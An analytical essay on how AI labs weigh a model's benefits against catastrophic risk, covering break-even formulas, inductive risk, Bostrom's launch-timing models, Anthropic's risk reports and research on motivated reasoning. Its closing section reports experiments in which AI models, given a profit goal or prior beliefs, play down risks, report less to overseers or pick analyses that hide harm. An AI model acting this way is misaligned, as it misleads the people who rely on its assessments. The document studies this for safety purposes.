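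The most important assumption is that a three-month delay would remove all of the danger. If it removes only a share r, waiting avoids only that share of the expected loss, and the formula becomes p* = bt / (bt + r(D + bT)). With b at 10, p* is 0.43% if the delay removes all of the danger, 0.85% if it removes half, and about 4% if it removes a tenth. If the delay removes none of the danger, the lab has no reason to prefer releasing in three months to releasing now, although never releasing the model might still be better than either.

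A lab's decision to accept more risk can depend more on its opinion of its own safety work than on its opinion of AI's benefits. A tester who thinks another three months of work would hardly make the model safer will see little point in waiting, even if she expects only modest benefits from it.

The right value of T depends on the kind of disaster. Fifty years might be right for a disaster that cripples civilisation. After a cyberattack that cost a trillion dollars, people would repair the damage and go on using AI. If governments reacted by halting AI for a year, T would be 12, and p* for a model worth 100 a month would be 12%. Great benefits justify accepting much more risk in cases like this, where the benefits would survive the disaster, but it would be a mistake to apply the same tolerance to disasters that would end the benefits.

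People who care less about the distant future will also tolerate more risk. At a discount rate of 3% a year, 50 years of benefits count for about 26 years' worth, and the ceiling on p* rises from 0.5% to about 1%.

Competition affects both sides of the calculation. If a rival is about to release an equally dangerous model, holding back removes less of the danger, so r falls and p* rises. This is the usual argument for relaxing precautions when competitors do not take them. But the rival's model would also supply many of the same benefits, so the world loses less from a delay. If people could get 90% of the benefits elsewhere, only the remaining 10% should count as lost. A lab that considers its rivals only when estimating the danger will therefore accept too much risk.

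The formula also covers only one decision, but labs release several models a year. A lab that accepted a 0.43% chance of catastrophe four times a year would have about a 16% chance of causing one within ten years.

### Two ways to count benefits wrongly

One error is to use the total benefit of AGI, which the lab leaders forecast, instead of the benefit a particular release adds. Suppose AI as a whole is worth 100 a month and this model contributes 10 of that. A three-month delay forgoes 30 in benefits. A catastrophe could destroy the benefits of all AI, so the loss is 1,000 in direct harm plus 60,000 in lost benefits, and the break-even probability of catastrophe, p*, is about 0.05%. Attributing the whole 100 to this release raises p* to 0.49%, which is ten times too high. Leaving out the lost future benefits as well raises it to 23%, more than 450 times too high.

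A lab can also err by counting the same benefits twice, once to raise the limit on the risk it accepts and again to lower its estimate of the risk. Suppose the evidence on a model points to a 2% chance of catastrophe, and the lab normally accepts no more than 0.5%. Even if the model's benefits justify raising the limit to 1%, the lab should hold the model back. But if enthusiasm about those benefits also leads the staff to read the evidence as showing a 0.8% chance, they will release it.

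Raising the limit or biasing the estimate would not have been enough alone for the model to pass. An unbiased estimate of 2% is above the raised limit, and the biased estimate of 0.8% is above the original one. The model passes because its benefits were counted twice, first openly in the limit and then in the risk estimate, where nobody could see their effect.

### How sure a tester needs to be

Developers could prevent double counting by ignoring a model's benefits when testing it. Testers would establish whether the model is dangerous, and executives would then decide what to do. Philosophers of science have argued for decades about whether anyone can separate the two jobs so cleanly.

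In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), Richard Rudner argued that evidence never proves a scientific hypothesis beyond all doubt, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We want to be much surer that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects.

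Ruling out a danger is a decision of this kind. If the lab wrongly rules out a danger, the loss is D + bT. If it wrongly treats a safe model as dangerous, it loses bt through needless delay. When b is 10, these losses are 7,000 and 30, so the lab should be more than 99.5% sure that the model is safe before releasing it. If b is 100 and the lab leaves out the lost future benefits, bT, the same calculation requires it to be only 77% sure.

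Under Rudner's argument, benefits can legitimately influence how much evidence to demand. Someone impatient for AI's benefits could use it to ask for less evidence, because false alarms also cause deaths by delaying those benefits. That is a fair point, but if the catastrophe would also destroy the benefits, larger benefits make both a missed catastrophe and a false alarm worse, so the required confidence hardly changes.

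The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses at all. They can report how probable each one is and leave the decision to whoever has to act. Rudner had already argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 1% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 1%, and had to decide that the evidence for it was good enough. Even so, a tester who reports a range of 0.5% to 3% gives her colleagues more information than one who reports only that the lab can rule the danger out, because they can see that a limit of 1% falls inside the range.

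Heather Douglas's *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) extended Rudner's argument to the choices scientists make well before they state a conclusion, for instance when they record their data. In one of her examples, pathologists looked at slides of liver tissue from rats that had eaten dioxin, a toxic pollutant, and judged which growths were cancerous. Experts who examined the same slides in 1978, 1980 and 1990 reached different results. Counting doubtful growths as cancer makes dioxin look more dangerous, which may lead to unnecessary regulation, while counting them as harmless may leave people exposed to a poison. Douglas thought scientists should consider both consequences when they make such judgements.

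AI testers also have to judge doubtful cases. A grader may have to decide whether a bioweapon plan with one serious gap counts as a success. Many such decisions go into a score, and an executive who receives only the score can't undo them. So leaving all the value judgements to executives wouldn't work, even if everyone wanted to.

In a later book, *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009), Douglas argued that values may help determine how much evidence is enough but must never take the place of evidence. By this standard, a tester may decide that she needs to be surer because people could die, or even that she can be a little less sure because a delay would do harm. But she may not conclude that the model is probably safe because it would do so much good.

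### Future people and people alive today

How much risk is worth taking also depends on whose benefits count. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has written one paper that favours safety over speed and another that is much more favourable to speed, mainly because he counted different people's benefits in each.

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom counts everyone who could ever live and concludes that reducing the risk of human extinction matters more than settling other galaxies sooner. He argues that those galaxies could support so many people that even a short delay would forfeit an enormous number of potential lives. But the galaxies will last for billions of years, so a delay of even a million years would waste only a tiny part of what they could support, while extinction would waste all of it. He estimates that lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of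 more than 10 million years.

The formula for p* gives the same result if T is very large. The highest probability of catastrophe worth accepting to avoid a three-month delay is 1 in 4 billion if one would destroy a billion years of benefits.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only the interests of people who already exist. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, because without a medical revolution everyone now alive will die within decades. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left, and that superintelligence could permanently give everyone a healthy 20-year-old's low risk of death. That would raise remaining life expectancy to about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, launching it increases life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which means x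 is below about 97%. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to people's lives, x must be below about 33%.

These figures compare launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it, but a lab with a finished model can usually also wait a few months. On Bostrom's assumptions, each person has a 1 in 40 chance of dying in any year, so about 0.6% of people would die during a three-month delay. If the delay made superintelligence safe, waiting would be better whenever the risk of launching now was above roughly 0.6%, which is close to the 0.5% ceiling in the worked example. Real death rates imply a lower limit, since 170,000 deaths a day come to about 15 million in three months, or 0.2% of the world's population. Even someone who cares only about people alive today, and expects AI to make them live for centuries, has little reason to accept a 5% risk if waiting three months would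 remove it.

Three months would probably not be enough, so Bostrom also models safety work that reduces the risk gradually. The table below gives some results from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* for a launch that would initially have a 20% chance of killing everyone.

| Share of the remaining risk that safety work removes each year | Best time to launch |
|---|---|
| 1% | Immediately |
| 10% | After 8 months |
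| 50% | After 2.6 years |
| 90% | After 1.3 years |

In the model, the best time to launch is latest when safety work proceeds at an intermediate pace. If the work is very slow, people die waiting for little added safety, whereas very fast work soon provides most of the safety they could hope for. With an initial risk of 1%, the best choice in the model is to launch immediately unless safety work is extraordinarily fast.

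Someone could share all of Bostrom's values and still disagree with him about when to launch, because they disagree about what safety researchers can achieve. The best time to launch also depends on how much people care about the distant future. If safety work makes no progress and the initial risk is 50%, launching immediately is best in the simplest version of the model, but with a discount rate of 3% a year, never launching is best.

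Increasing the benefits has a more limited effect. Bostrom finds that even if life after superintelligence were 10,000 times better than life today, launching it immediately would not always be best. Once the future is good enough, living to see it matters most, so the best launch time balances the danger of launching too soon against the danger of dying while waiting.

He advises moving quickly to AGI and then pausing before fully deploying it. He expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have the finished system, because they can probe it directly and use it to help with their work. In many of his scenarios, the best pause lasts between a few months and a few years. So although he broadly favours speed, he still recommends patience when a lab has a finished model and must decide whether to release it.

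Bostrom also adds safety tests to a version of the model where nobody knows at first how dangerous the system is. The tests improve the expected outcome in all eight of his scenarios, though never by more than 4%. They lengthen the average wait by up to about two years in some scenarios and shorten it by about as much in others. Someone who wants superintelligence soon therefore has a reason to want honest testing, since a good result they could trust would let them launch earlier.

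The comparison with surgery has an obvious weakness, because a patient accepts risk only for himself, whereas a lab that launches superintelligence accepts it for everybody, including healthy children and people who would have refused. Bostrom also leaves out future generations in this paper, and he warns that judging the best timing overall would require considering them.

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones asks how long a society should run an AI that makes people richer but might kill them all. In one example, the AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year and has a 1% chance of causing extinction each year. At the start, people value a year of life at about six times what they consume in a year. As they get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they become less willing to gamble. They should switch the AI off when a year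 of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, which is the growth rate divided by the annual risk.

How long people should run the AI depends on how quickly extra money loses its value. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, they should run it for 40 years. They would face a 33% chance of extinction and, if they survived, end up about 55 times richer. If each doubling adds only half as much well-being as the last, they should stop after four or five years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a total risk of about 4%. If the annual risk is 2%, they should never switch the AI on, because the growth rate divided by the risk is only five, and a year of life is already worth more than that at the start.

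In these examples, AI only makes people richer. As Bostrom notes in his summary of Jones's work, people can accept far more risk if AI also lowers the death rate. This is because a longer life remains valuable to people who already have plenty of money. Lab leaders promise both wealth and cures, but only the cures make a strong case for taking large risks, and they would have to get through clinical trials.

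### How Anthropic weighs benefits in writing

Anthropic is the most explicit of the frontier labs about weighing benefits against risks. In its May 2025 policy, it described its commitment as keeping risks "below acceptable levels". It now requires every risk report to explain whether the benefits justify the risks, and its July 2026 policy still lists among its aims that the benefits of its models should exceed their costs.

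Anthropic published the first report under this rule, its *Risk Report* (2026), in February. The section on benefits covers only the company's "differential impacts", meaning the good that Anthropic does beyond what the AI industry would do anyway. This is the right thing to measure, and it avoids crediting one company with everything AI might achieve.

Anthropic says it puts extra effort into especially valuable uses of AI. For example, it gives non-profit organisations discounts of 70 to 75%, and in the previous four weeks more than 10,000 scientists had used its tools to search the scientific literature. It also develops safety techniques and tries to make them cheap and practical enough for competitors to adopt, which it thinks is hard to do without running a competitive AI company. It warns governments and the public about AI's dangers, and believes its warnings are more credible because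 it builds leading models itself.

Anthropic states its decision in two sentences. It considers the risks low, but says its work may be speeding up the whole industry in ways that are hard to analyse. It concludes that developing and deploying its models passes "a societal cost-benefit test" because it keeps the company in a position to do good. It doesn't estimate the total benefit or say how much risk that benefit would justify.

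This test compares continuing as a frontier lab with ceasing to be one. Anthropic could pass it easily and still release a particular model three months too early. Assessing the timing of that release would require knowing what the release added, how much safer a delay would have made it, and what a catastrophe would have destroyed. A judgement about the company as a whole doesn't cover any of these.

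Anthropic repeated the exercise in August and raised its risk rating for misaligned models from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that the company again found that its models passed the societal cost-benefit test.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), lists the benefits that Anthropic claimed, including the long delay before wider access to its model Mythos Preview, its limits on the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, its support for some safety laws, and its robust safeguards. Anthropic already takes the safeguards into account when it judges how large the risks are. They can also count as a benefit if other labs copy them, but if they only make Anthropic's own models less dangerous, listing them as a benefit counts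 them twice.

Mowshowitz's reaction to Anthropic's favourable conclusion about its own work was "They would think that." He considers it obvious that Anthropic cannot be objective about whether its work is good for the world, though he sees both sides of the argument and thinks a lot depends on how the company behaves in future. His objection is a reason to give the conclusion little weight if it rests only on Anthropic's word, but it doesn't show that the conclusion is wrong, since people with an interest in an argument are sometimes right.

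The best reply is that outsiders can check a judgement that a company has published. Anthropic (2026) makes a similar case in its June proposals for AI regulation, which would have developers publish a risk report at least every six months so that governments, evaluators and the public have a record of how they manage risk. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers the February report, METR points out that Anthropic's conclusion about automated research rested mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff, because most of the tests had become too easy for the model. Readers can then ask whether 16 people were enough and whether they were the right people to survey.

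METR was checking a claim about risk, and claims about benefits are harder to check. In an August discussion of biological weapons quoted by Mowshowitz, Anthropic noted that a 1% annual chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage. A company that added that much risk would have to add benefits on the same scale every year to offset it. The February report contains no comparable figure for the benefits, so a reader who suspects that Anthropic has overestimated them has no number to dispute.

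No one has the specific job of checking the claimed benefits. In its rules, Anthropic asks external reviewers to assess the report's information, reasoning and redactions. Reviewers could question the benefits when assessing the reasoning, but the rules don't tell them to. External review is compulsory only for reports that cover highly capable models and leave out important information. Anthropic says that since April 2026 its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its public mission, has also been able to request a review. Mowshowitz notes that the Trust did not request one for the August report.

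Comparing benefit with risk is even harder for a model that Anthropic keeps to itself. Axios reports that the company uses a system called Model 2 heavily for coding and generating data, and has no plans to release it. If such a model escaped control or was stolen, people outside the company could suffer, yet they benefit only indirectly, through whatever Anthropic does with the model's work. Nearly all of the case for accepting the risk therefore depends on whether Anthropic's success is good for everyone else, and Mowshowitz trusts the company least on that question.

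In February, Anthropic said it might discuss the benefits in more detail if the risks increased. This is a sensible way to save effort, because a small risk needs little justification. But it also means the company would make its fullest case for the benefits when it most needs them to be large. An estimate made before anything depended on it would be more convincing.

The policy adds a check for the hardest cases. If Anthropic thinks the risk from the industry as a whole is high, and wants to go ahead partly because other labs' models are dangerous anyway, it must analyse the benefits of doing so. If that argument plays a major part in the decision, the board and the Trust must explicitly approve the risk report, along with the two executives who normally decide.

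### Whether other rules let benefits count

Other frameworks give benefits a smaller or vaguer role. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to release a model that has reached the High threshold once its safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. The framework has no separate step for weighing that risk against the benefits. Google DeepMind says it wants to balance safety with innovation, which allows benefits to be considered but doesn't specify how much they should count.

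Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) said that developers should consider both benefits and risks when deciding how to build and release AI, but it also set fixed limits. If a model reached the high-risk threshold, Meta would not release it until it had reduced the risk. If it reached the critical threshold, Meta would stop developing it. Benefits could therefore influence decisions below these limits but not justify crossing them.

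The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI law, also relies on limits. Companies that sign it describe in advance how they will decide whether a risk is acceptable, and they allow a safety margin. They may proceed only if the risks are acceptable by their own criteria. These criteria are supposed to be based mainly on what a model can do, though the code also mentions the model's tendencies and estimates of risk. A company that wanted benefits to count would have to propose a suitable criterion and justify it.

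Fixed limits suit the worst catastrophes, because the tolerated probability of these hardly depends on the benefits. They also make double counting harder, because enthusiasm about a model can still distort the risk estimate but can no longer raise the limit. But somebody has to choose the limit and decide when a risk is "sufficiently" small, and that person may have AI's benefits in mind without writing them down. Anthropic's two sentences give little justification, but outsiders can see from them that benefits played a part in the decision.

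## Does expecting a benefit make people see less risk?

A lab counts a model's benefits twice only if enthusiasm about them also lowers its estimate of the danger. Psychologists have found a similar effect in experiments, mostly with students and members of the public judging familiar technologies. Nobody appears to have run such an experiment on the people who test frontier models, so any conclusion about them depends on how well the existing results apply to them.

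### The affect heuristic

People's ratings of risk and benefit usually move in opposite directions, and those who think a technology is very useful tend to think it is safe as well. If people judged risk and benefit separately, the ratings should rise together or be unrelated, because there is some reason to expect risky things to be useful. Societies put up with cars and surgery because of their benefits, and tend to ban things that are both dangerous and useless.

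In 1994 the psychologists Ali Alhakami and Paul Slovic found that people who liked a technology overall rated its risks low and its benefits high, and people who disliked it did the reverse. *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, 2000) named the shortcut behind this the affect heuristic. Psychologists use "affect" to mean a feeling that something is good or bad. On this account, someone asked how dangerous nuclear power is consults their general feeling about it, and they use the same feeling to judge its benefits.

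The 1994 results allowed another explanation. People might have weighed risk against benefit carefully and then reported the net result on whichever scale they were given. To check this, Finucane and colleagues asked 54 Australian students to rate the risks and benefits of 23 items, such as cars and pesticides. About half had roughly five seconds for each rating, and the rest had no time limit. If the negative link between risk and benefit ratings comes from careful weighing, time pressure should weaken it, but if the link comes from feelings, time pressure should strengthen it. The link was stronger under time pressure, with a correlation across students for a typical item of −0.37, compared with −0.12 without time pressure (0 means no link and −1 a perfect negative link). When the researchers instead calculated each student's correlation across the items, the difference was smaller and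 only just approached statistical significance.

Their other experiment bears more directly on AI labs. They asked 213 students at the University of Oregon to rate nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives, read a short text about each, and rate them again. Each student's texts supported only one of four claims: that the benefits were high, that the benefits were low, that the risks were high, or that the risks were low. The high-benefit text on nuclear power, for example, covered oil imports and growing demand for electricity but not accidents or waste. It gave students who judged risk separately from benefit no obvious reason to change their risk ratings. Yet for all three technologies, the average risk rating fell after students read about high benefits. Reading about risk also changed benefit ratings. After reading that nuclear power was safe, students raised their average rating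 of its benefits from 5.25 to 6.02 on a ten-point scale.

Individual students were much less predictable than the averages. Only half of the attempts to change a rating moved it in the intended direction. When they did, the other rating moved as predicted in 45% of cases, did not change in 31% and moved opposite to the prediction in 23%.

*Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2022) repeated this experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. Texts about high benefits lowered the average risk rating by 0.62 points out of ten. Texts about low benefits did not raise it, though the theory predicts that they should. The result that matters for AI labs, that high benefits lower perceived risk, was therefore replicated in a large sample, but the effect is modest.

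Efendic and colleagues point out that neither experiment shows that feelings cause the effect. People may take "risky" to mean "bad" and "beneficial" to mean "good". The high-benefit text also mentioned that nuclear power already supplied a substantial share of American electricity, and some readers may have sensibly inferred that a country would not rely so heavily on something very dangerous. That inference would not apply to an unreleased AI model, which has no record of safe use.

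The effect could be larger or smaller among testers at an AI lab. Testers have detailed results to judge from, which might weaken it, while the students had only a paragraph. But a tester may have heard every week for years that AI will bring cures and abundance, and the students read about the benefits only once. Testers also work under deadlines, though a release date three weeks away is a different kind of pressure from a five-second time limit.

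### How AI experts weigh risk against benefit

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) looked at how AI experts combine judgements of risk and benefit. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, they surveyed 119 academic AI experts and 1,100 members of the German public. Each participant saw 15 of 71 short statements about what AI might do within ten years, from improving people's health to destroying humanity. They rated how likely each development was, how risky it was for them personally, how useful it would be, and whether it would be good or bad overall.

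The researchers then estimated how strongly perceived risk and perceived benefit each predicted a person's overall judgement of AI. The table shows average ratings on a scale from −100 to +100.

| | AI experts | German public |
|---|---|---|
| Average perceived risk | 19 | 35 |
| Average perceived benefit | 15 | −5 |
| Weight of risk in the overall judgement | −0.20 | −0.36 |
| Weight of benefit in the overall judgement | 0.62 | 0.70 |
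| Correlation between perceived risk and benefit | −0.30 | −0.64 |

In their overall judgements, the experts gave risk about half as much weight as the public did. The experts gave benefit about three times as much weight as risk, and the public gave it about twice as much weight as risk. If people at the labs weigh risk and benefit as these experts did, they would need a more alarming result than a member of the public would before opposing a model.

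A low weight on risk, however, concerns how much a given danger should count against AI, so it is closer to a high tolerated probability than to a low estimate of risk. Only the last row of the table bears on the affect heuristic, and there the experts showed less sign of it than the public. Their ratings of risk and benefit were much less opposed, as one would expect if they judged the two more separately. They also did not play down every danger, since they gave AI that "knows everything about me" a higher risk rating than the public did.

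Like the surveys of experts' hopes, this one cannot show what causes what. Experts may give risk less weight because they hope for so much, because the field attracts people who worry little, or because they know that some of the risks are manageable. The sample is also limited, since the researchers recruited experts partly through their own academic contacts and 77 of the 119 were from Germany. The experts' answers were quick reactions to one-line scenarios, not interpretations of test results, and Brauner and colleagues regard them as closer to feelings than to considered judgements.

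### Asking more of unwelcome results

The affect heuristic concerns general impressions, and a tester with a favourable impression of a model could still change her mind when the results arrive. Research on motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence in a way that favours the conclusion one wants, deals with that later stage. According to Kunda (1990), people who want a particular answer still think about the evidence, but they choose the methods most likely to produce that answer, while people who want an accurate answer choose the methods they consider most appropriate.

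Peter Ditto and David Lopez tested one form of this in 1992. Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions* describes their experiment. They told people that a saliva test would show whether they had a dangerous enzyme deficiency. They told some that the test strip would change colour if they were healthy, and others that it would change colour if they were ill. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed, so the first group got what looked like bad news. That group waited longer before accepting that the test was finished, and were more likely to test themselves again. They also thought of more things in their recent lives that might have upset the result, and rated the test as less accurate.

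In another of their experiments, people needed less evidence for a verdict they preferred. They turned over cards with unflattering information about a student's intelligence and could stop whenever they had reached a conclusion. People who liked the student kept turning cards in search of something good, while those who disliked him "turned over a few cards, shrugged and called it a day", as the psychologist Dan Gilbert wrote in a newspaper article quoted by Decision Science News.

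A tester who stops after a low danger score but keeps checking after a high one behaves in much the same way. The stakes differ, though, because Ditto and Lopez's participants feared for their own health. Someone who expects AI to cure diseases might want good news just as badly, but that is an assumption.

A tester usually has several results that disagree. *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979) is the classic study of how people respond to mixed evidence. The researchers gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two invented studies, one suggesting that it deterred murder and the other that it did not. Both groups found the study that agreed with them more convincing and better conducted. The researchers had swapped the two studies' methods for half of the participants, so differences in method could not explain this result. Although everyone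 had read equally mixed evidence, both groups said they held their original views more strongly by the end.

Later studies more strongly support the idea that people judge evidence by their existing beliefs than the idea that mixed evidence makes those beliefs more extreme. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found in four studies a substantial bias in how people judged essays on controversial subjects. Edwards and Smith (1996) found that people spent longer examining arguments against their beliefs and judged them weaker. But *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996) reports that people seldom move from a moderate view to an extreme one after reading mixed evidence. Mixed test results might therefore leave a team of testers as confident as before, but no more so, and that confidence would be enough for a release.

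These tendencies could lead developers to read ambiguous evidence as reassuring even if everyone involved is honest. Suppose a team has ten test results on a new model, five alarming and five comforting, and close examination would reveal serious flaws in two of the alarming results and two of the comforting ones. The team hopes the model is safe, so the comforting results look right and it puts them in the report without checking them. The alarming results look odd, so the team examines them, finds the two flawed ones and drops them. It can then truthfully write that most of its remaining results, five out of eight, point to safety. If it had examined all ten, it would have been left with three alarming results and three comforting ones.

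Repeating a test only after an alarming score makes the problem worse. Suppose a model is so close to a threshold that each run of a test has an even chance of an alarming score. A team that always accepts the first score will report an alarm half the time. If it repeats the test once after an alarming score and reports the new score, it will report an alarm a quarter of the time. With up to two repeats, it will report an alarm one time in eight.

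Checking alarming results is good practice, as it was when OpenAI retested Astra. The bias comes from checking reassuring results less carefully.

### When a sceptical tester is right

A tester may have good reason to doubt an alarming result. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, combines that evidence with what a person already had reason to believe (the prior).

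Suppose a test raises the alarm for 80% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones, and a tester thinks there is a 1% chance that her model is dangerous. Among 10,000 such models, 100 would be dangerous and 9,900 harmless, so the alarm would go off for 80 dangerous models and 990 harmless ones. If it goes off for her model, the chance that the model is dangerous is 80 in 1,070, or about 7%. A colleague who initially put the chance at 50% should now put it at about 89%. Both have read the result correctly, but they still disagree because they started with different estimates.

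This reply weakens some of the evidence for motivated reasoning. Ditto and Lopez's participants mostly felt well, so they had a reason to doubt a test that indicated they were ill. People who have read a lot about the death penalty may reasonably think a study with a surprising result is more likely to contain a mistake. Yang (2026), in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, notes that a Bayesian and a motivated reasoner can reach the same conclusion from the same evidence, so telling them apart requires looking at how they reached it.

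One sign is how a person responds to repeated alarms. The tester who began at 1% should move to about 39% after a second independent alarm and to about 84% after a third. A strong prior can justify dismissing one alarm, but not finding a new reason to dismiss each one. She can show good faith by saying in advance how many alarms would change her mind.

Another sign of bias is judging the same method differently depending on its result. For example, a team might reject a trial with 20 volunteers as too small when it suggests danger, then accept a trial of the same size when it suggests safety. A Bayesian may trust a surprising result somewhat less, but the number of volunteers needed for a precise answer does not depend on whether the team likes the answer.

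The most decisive comparison would change only what people want. A researcher could randomly assign testers to two groups, give both groups identical results, and tell only one that the model is likely to speed up cancer research. The description of the benefit must not reveal anything new about the model's abilities. If the groups then give different probabilities of danger, random assignment rules out a difference in priors as the explanation. The high-benefit texts about nuclear power came close to this design, but they also implied that the technology was already in wide use.

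Bayes' rule also doesn't determine where a prior should come from. A 1% prior based on how earlier models behaved has some evidence behind it, though that evidence quickly becomes outdated if each model is much more capable than the last. If the prior comes from a feeling that a model built to do so much good is unlikely to do harm, it is already biased by the affect heuristic, and correct arithmetic won't remove that bias.

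### Are people too optimistic in general?

Testers might also lean towards reassurance because most people do. Psychologists call this optimism bias, a tendency to overestimate the chance of good outcomes and underestimate the chance of bad ones. In 1980 Neil Weinstein asked students to compare their own chances of various events with those of their classmates. On average, they thought good events were more likely to happen to them and bad events less likely. Because the students as a group could not have better chances than average, Weinstein concluded that they were unrealistically optimistic.

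Adam Harris and Ulrike Hahn objected in 2011 that realistic people could produce such answers. If 5% of people will get a certain disease and everyone somehow knows whether they will be among them, 95% can correctly say that their risk is below average. On a scale from −3 (far below average) to +3 (far above), those 95% would answer −3 and the rest +3. The mean would be −2.7, which looks like extreme optimism even though everyone answered correctly. Many of the misfortunes in such surveys are rare, so this problem is common.

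In *How Unrealistic Optimism Is Maintained in the Face of Reality* (2011), Tali Sharot, Christoph Korn and Raymond Dolan asked people to estimate their chances of 80 misfortunes, such as Alzheimer's disease or robbery, told them how common each one was, and asked again. People changed their estimates more when the figure was better than their own estimate than when it was worse. If testers do the same, a comforting score will change their estimate of the risk more than an equally informative alarming one.

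Punit Shah, Adam Harris and colleagues argued in *A Pessimistic View of Optimistic Belief Updating* (2016) that this measure was also faulty. A keen runner might put her own risk of heart disease at 10% and then learn that the average is 30%. The original measure counts this as bad news. But if she had thought the average was 40%, it is good news, and she should lower her estimate. For reasons like this, simulated people who followed Bayes' rule exactly could look biased. The researchers also found no evidence of optimistic updating in five experiments of their own.

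Neil Garrett and Sharot replied in 2017 with three further tests meant to meet these objections, and reported that the bias remained. In 2022, Jason Burton, Harris and colleagues applied the method to neutral events, for which neither direction counts as good news, and still found lopsided updating, which suggests that the method alone can create the pattern. The dispute is unsettled, so it would be unwise to rest a case against AI labs on a universal optimism bias. The case doesn't require one, because a tester who is pessimistic about her own health can still strongly hope that a particular model passes.

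### AI models as graders

Labs now use AI models, not only people, to score many of their safety tests. Researchers can run an experiment on a model thousands of times with exactly the same evidence. They did this in two 2026 experiments, although neither used AI safety tests as the evidence.

*The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) tested eight models as assistants at a fictional maker of cleaning products. Each model read one document with an ambiguous warning sign, such as accidents rising from one to two to four over three quarters, along with a company expert's reassuring explanation. In some runs, the instructions also said the model's primary objective was to maximise profitability. They did not tell it to play down risks, and they warned it against both missing serious problems and raising trivial ones.

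Across 3,600 runs, the profit instruction made models 6.8 percentage points more likely to dismiss the risk. They recommended telling the company's board in 61% of runs, down from 74% without the instruction. They also began to rate some problems as low in severity, which they had almost never done without it (0.3% of the time). More than 99% of their written reasoning acknowledged the danger, but they became less likely to write that an accident would cost more than an investigation, and more likely to give profit as a reason for not pursuing the problem.

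So compares this to motivated reasoning in people. One could object that the models were only following instructions, and that a model with a duty to maximise profit may take "severity" to mean severity for the business. He accepts that the severity scale does not rule this out, and therefore puts more weight on the drop in reports to the board. He also argues that if the models were merely obeying, they would have become stricter when their instructions named safety as the objective, but in a follow-up experiment that instruction changed almost nothing. However, the models may already have been reading such documents with safety in mind, in which case the instruction added nothing new.

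The effect varied widely between models. It exceeded 15 points in OpenAI's o4-mini and xAI's Grok 3 Mini, and was close to zero in Claude Haiku 4.5 and two others. In a small preliminary test, it shrank from about 20 points to 3 when o4-mini had to reason at greater length. Similarly, the students linked risk and benefit more tightly when they were in a hurry. Most of these models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, so the exact figures are weak evidence about the graders that labs use now.

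Yang's experiment used newer models and tested beliefs instead of goals. Four AI agents, meaning models that can run their own analyses, examined 20,000 invented medical records to decide whether an exposure caused throat cancer. The numbers were the same whether the exposure was called alcohol or a COVID-19 vaccine. All four agents had earlier judged alcohol the more likely cause. The exposure was harmful in these data, but an agent could hide much of the harm by adjusting for medical visits and medicines that came after the exposure. This adjustment is a mistake because the exposure can affect both.

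Three of the four agents consistently found that alcohol caused cancer but usually failed to find that the vaccine did. This difference could be Bayesian, since it is reasonable to want more evidence for a less likely claim. To test whether that explained it, Yang built a second set of records in which the exposure was harmless but the same mistaken adjustment made it look harmful. The table shows how often each agent chose the mistaken analysis as its final answer.

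| Agent | Harmful exposure: alcohol | Harmful exposure: vaccine | Harmless exposure: alcohol | Harmless exposure: vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6% | 66% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 8% | 12% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 40% | 72% | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

GLM-5.2 chose the mistaken analysis for the vaccine 72% of the time when that analysis hid real harm, and never when it showed harm that wasn't there. An agent that sincerely thought this was the right way to study vaccines would have used it on both sets of records. The agents also tended to keep working after finding the correct analysis if its result contradicted their beliefs. In the harmful data, Claude Opus 4.8 ran an average of 4.5 further commands for the vaccine and 1.1 for alcohol. Yang calls the evidence for motivated reasoning suggestive. It is also uneven, since Claude showed no such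 preference in the harmless data and GPT-5.6 Sol never chose the mistaken analysis.

A lab that uses a model to grade its safety tests cannot assume that it has removed human bias. Instructions that describe the company's mission, or a tendency learned in training to treat similar models as harmless, could affect how the grader scores a doubtful answer. Nobody has shown that this happens, but a lab could test it fairly easily by giving a grader the same answers with and without a description of the model's benefits. The same test would be much harder to run on the lab's own staff.

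### Hope for ability and hope for safety

Psychological research so far treats hope about AI as a single attitude. But it matters a great deal whether a safety tester hopes that AI will be able to do remarkable things or that people will be able to keep it safe.

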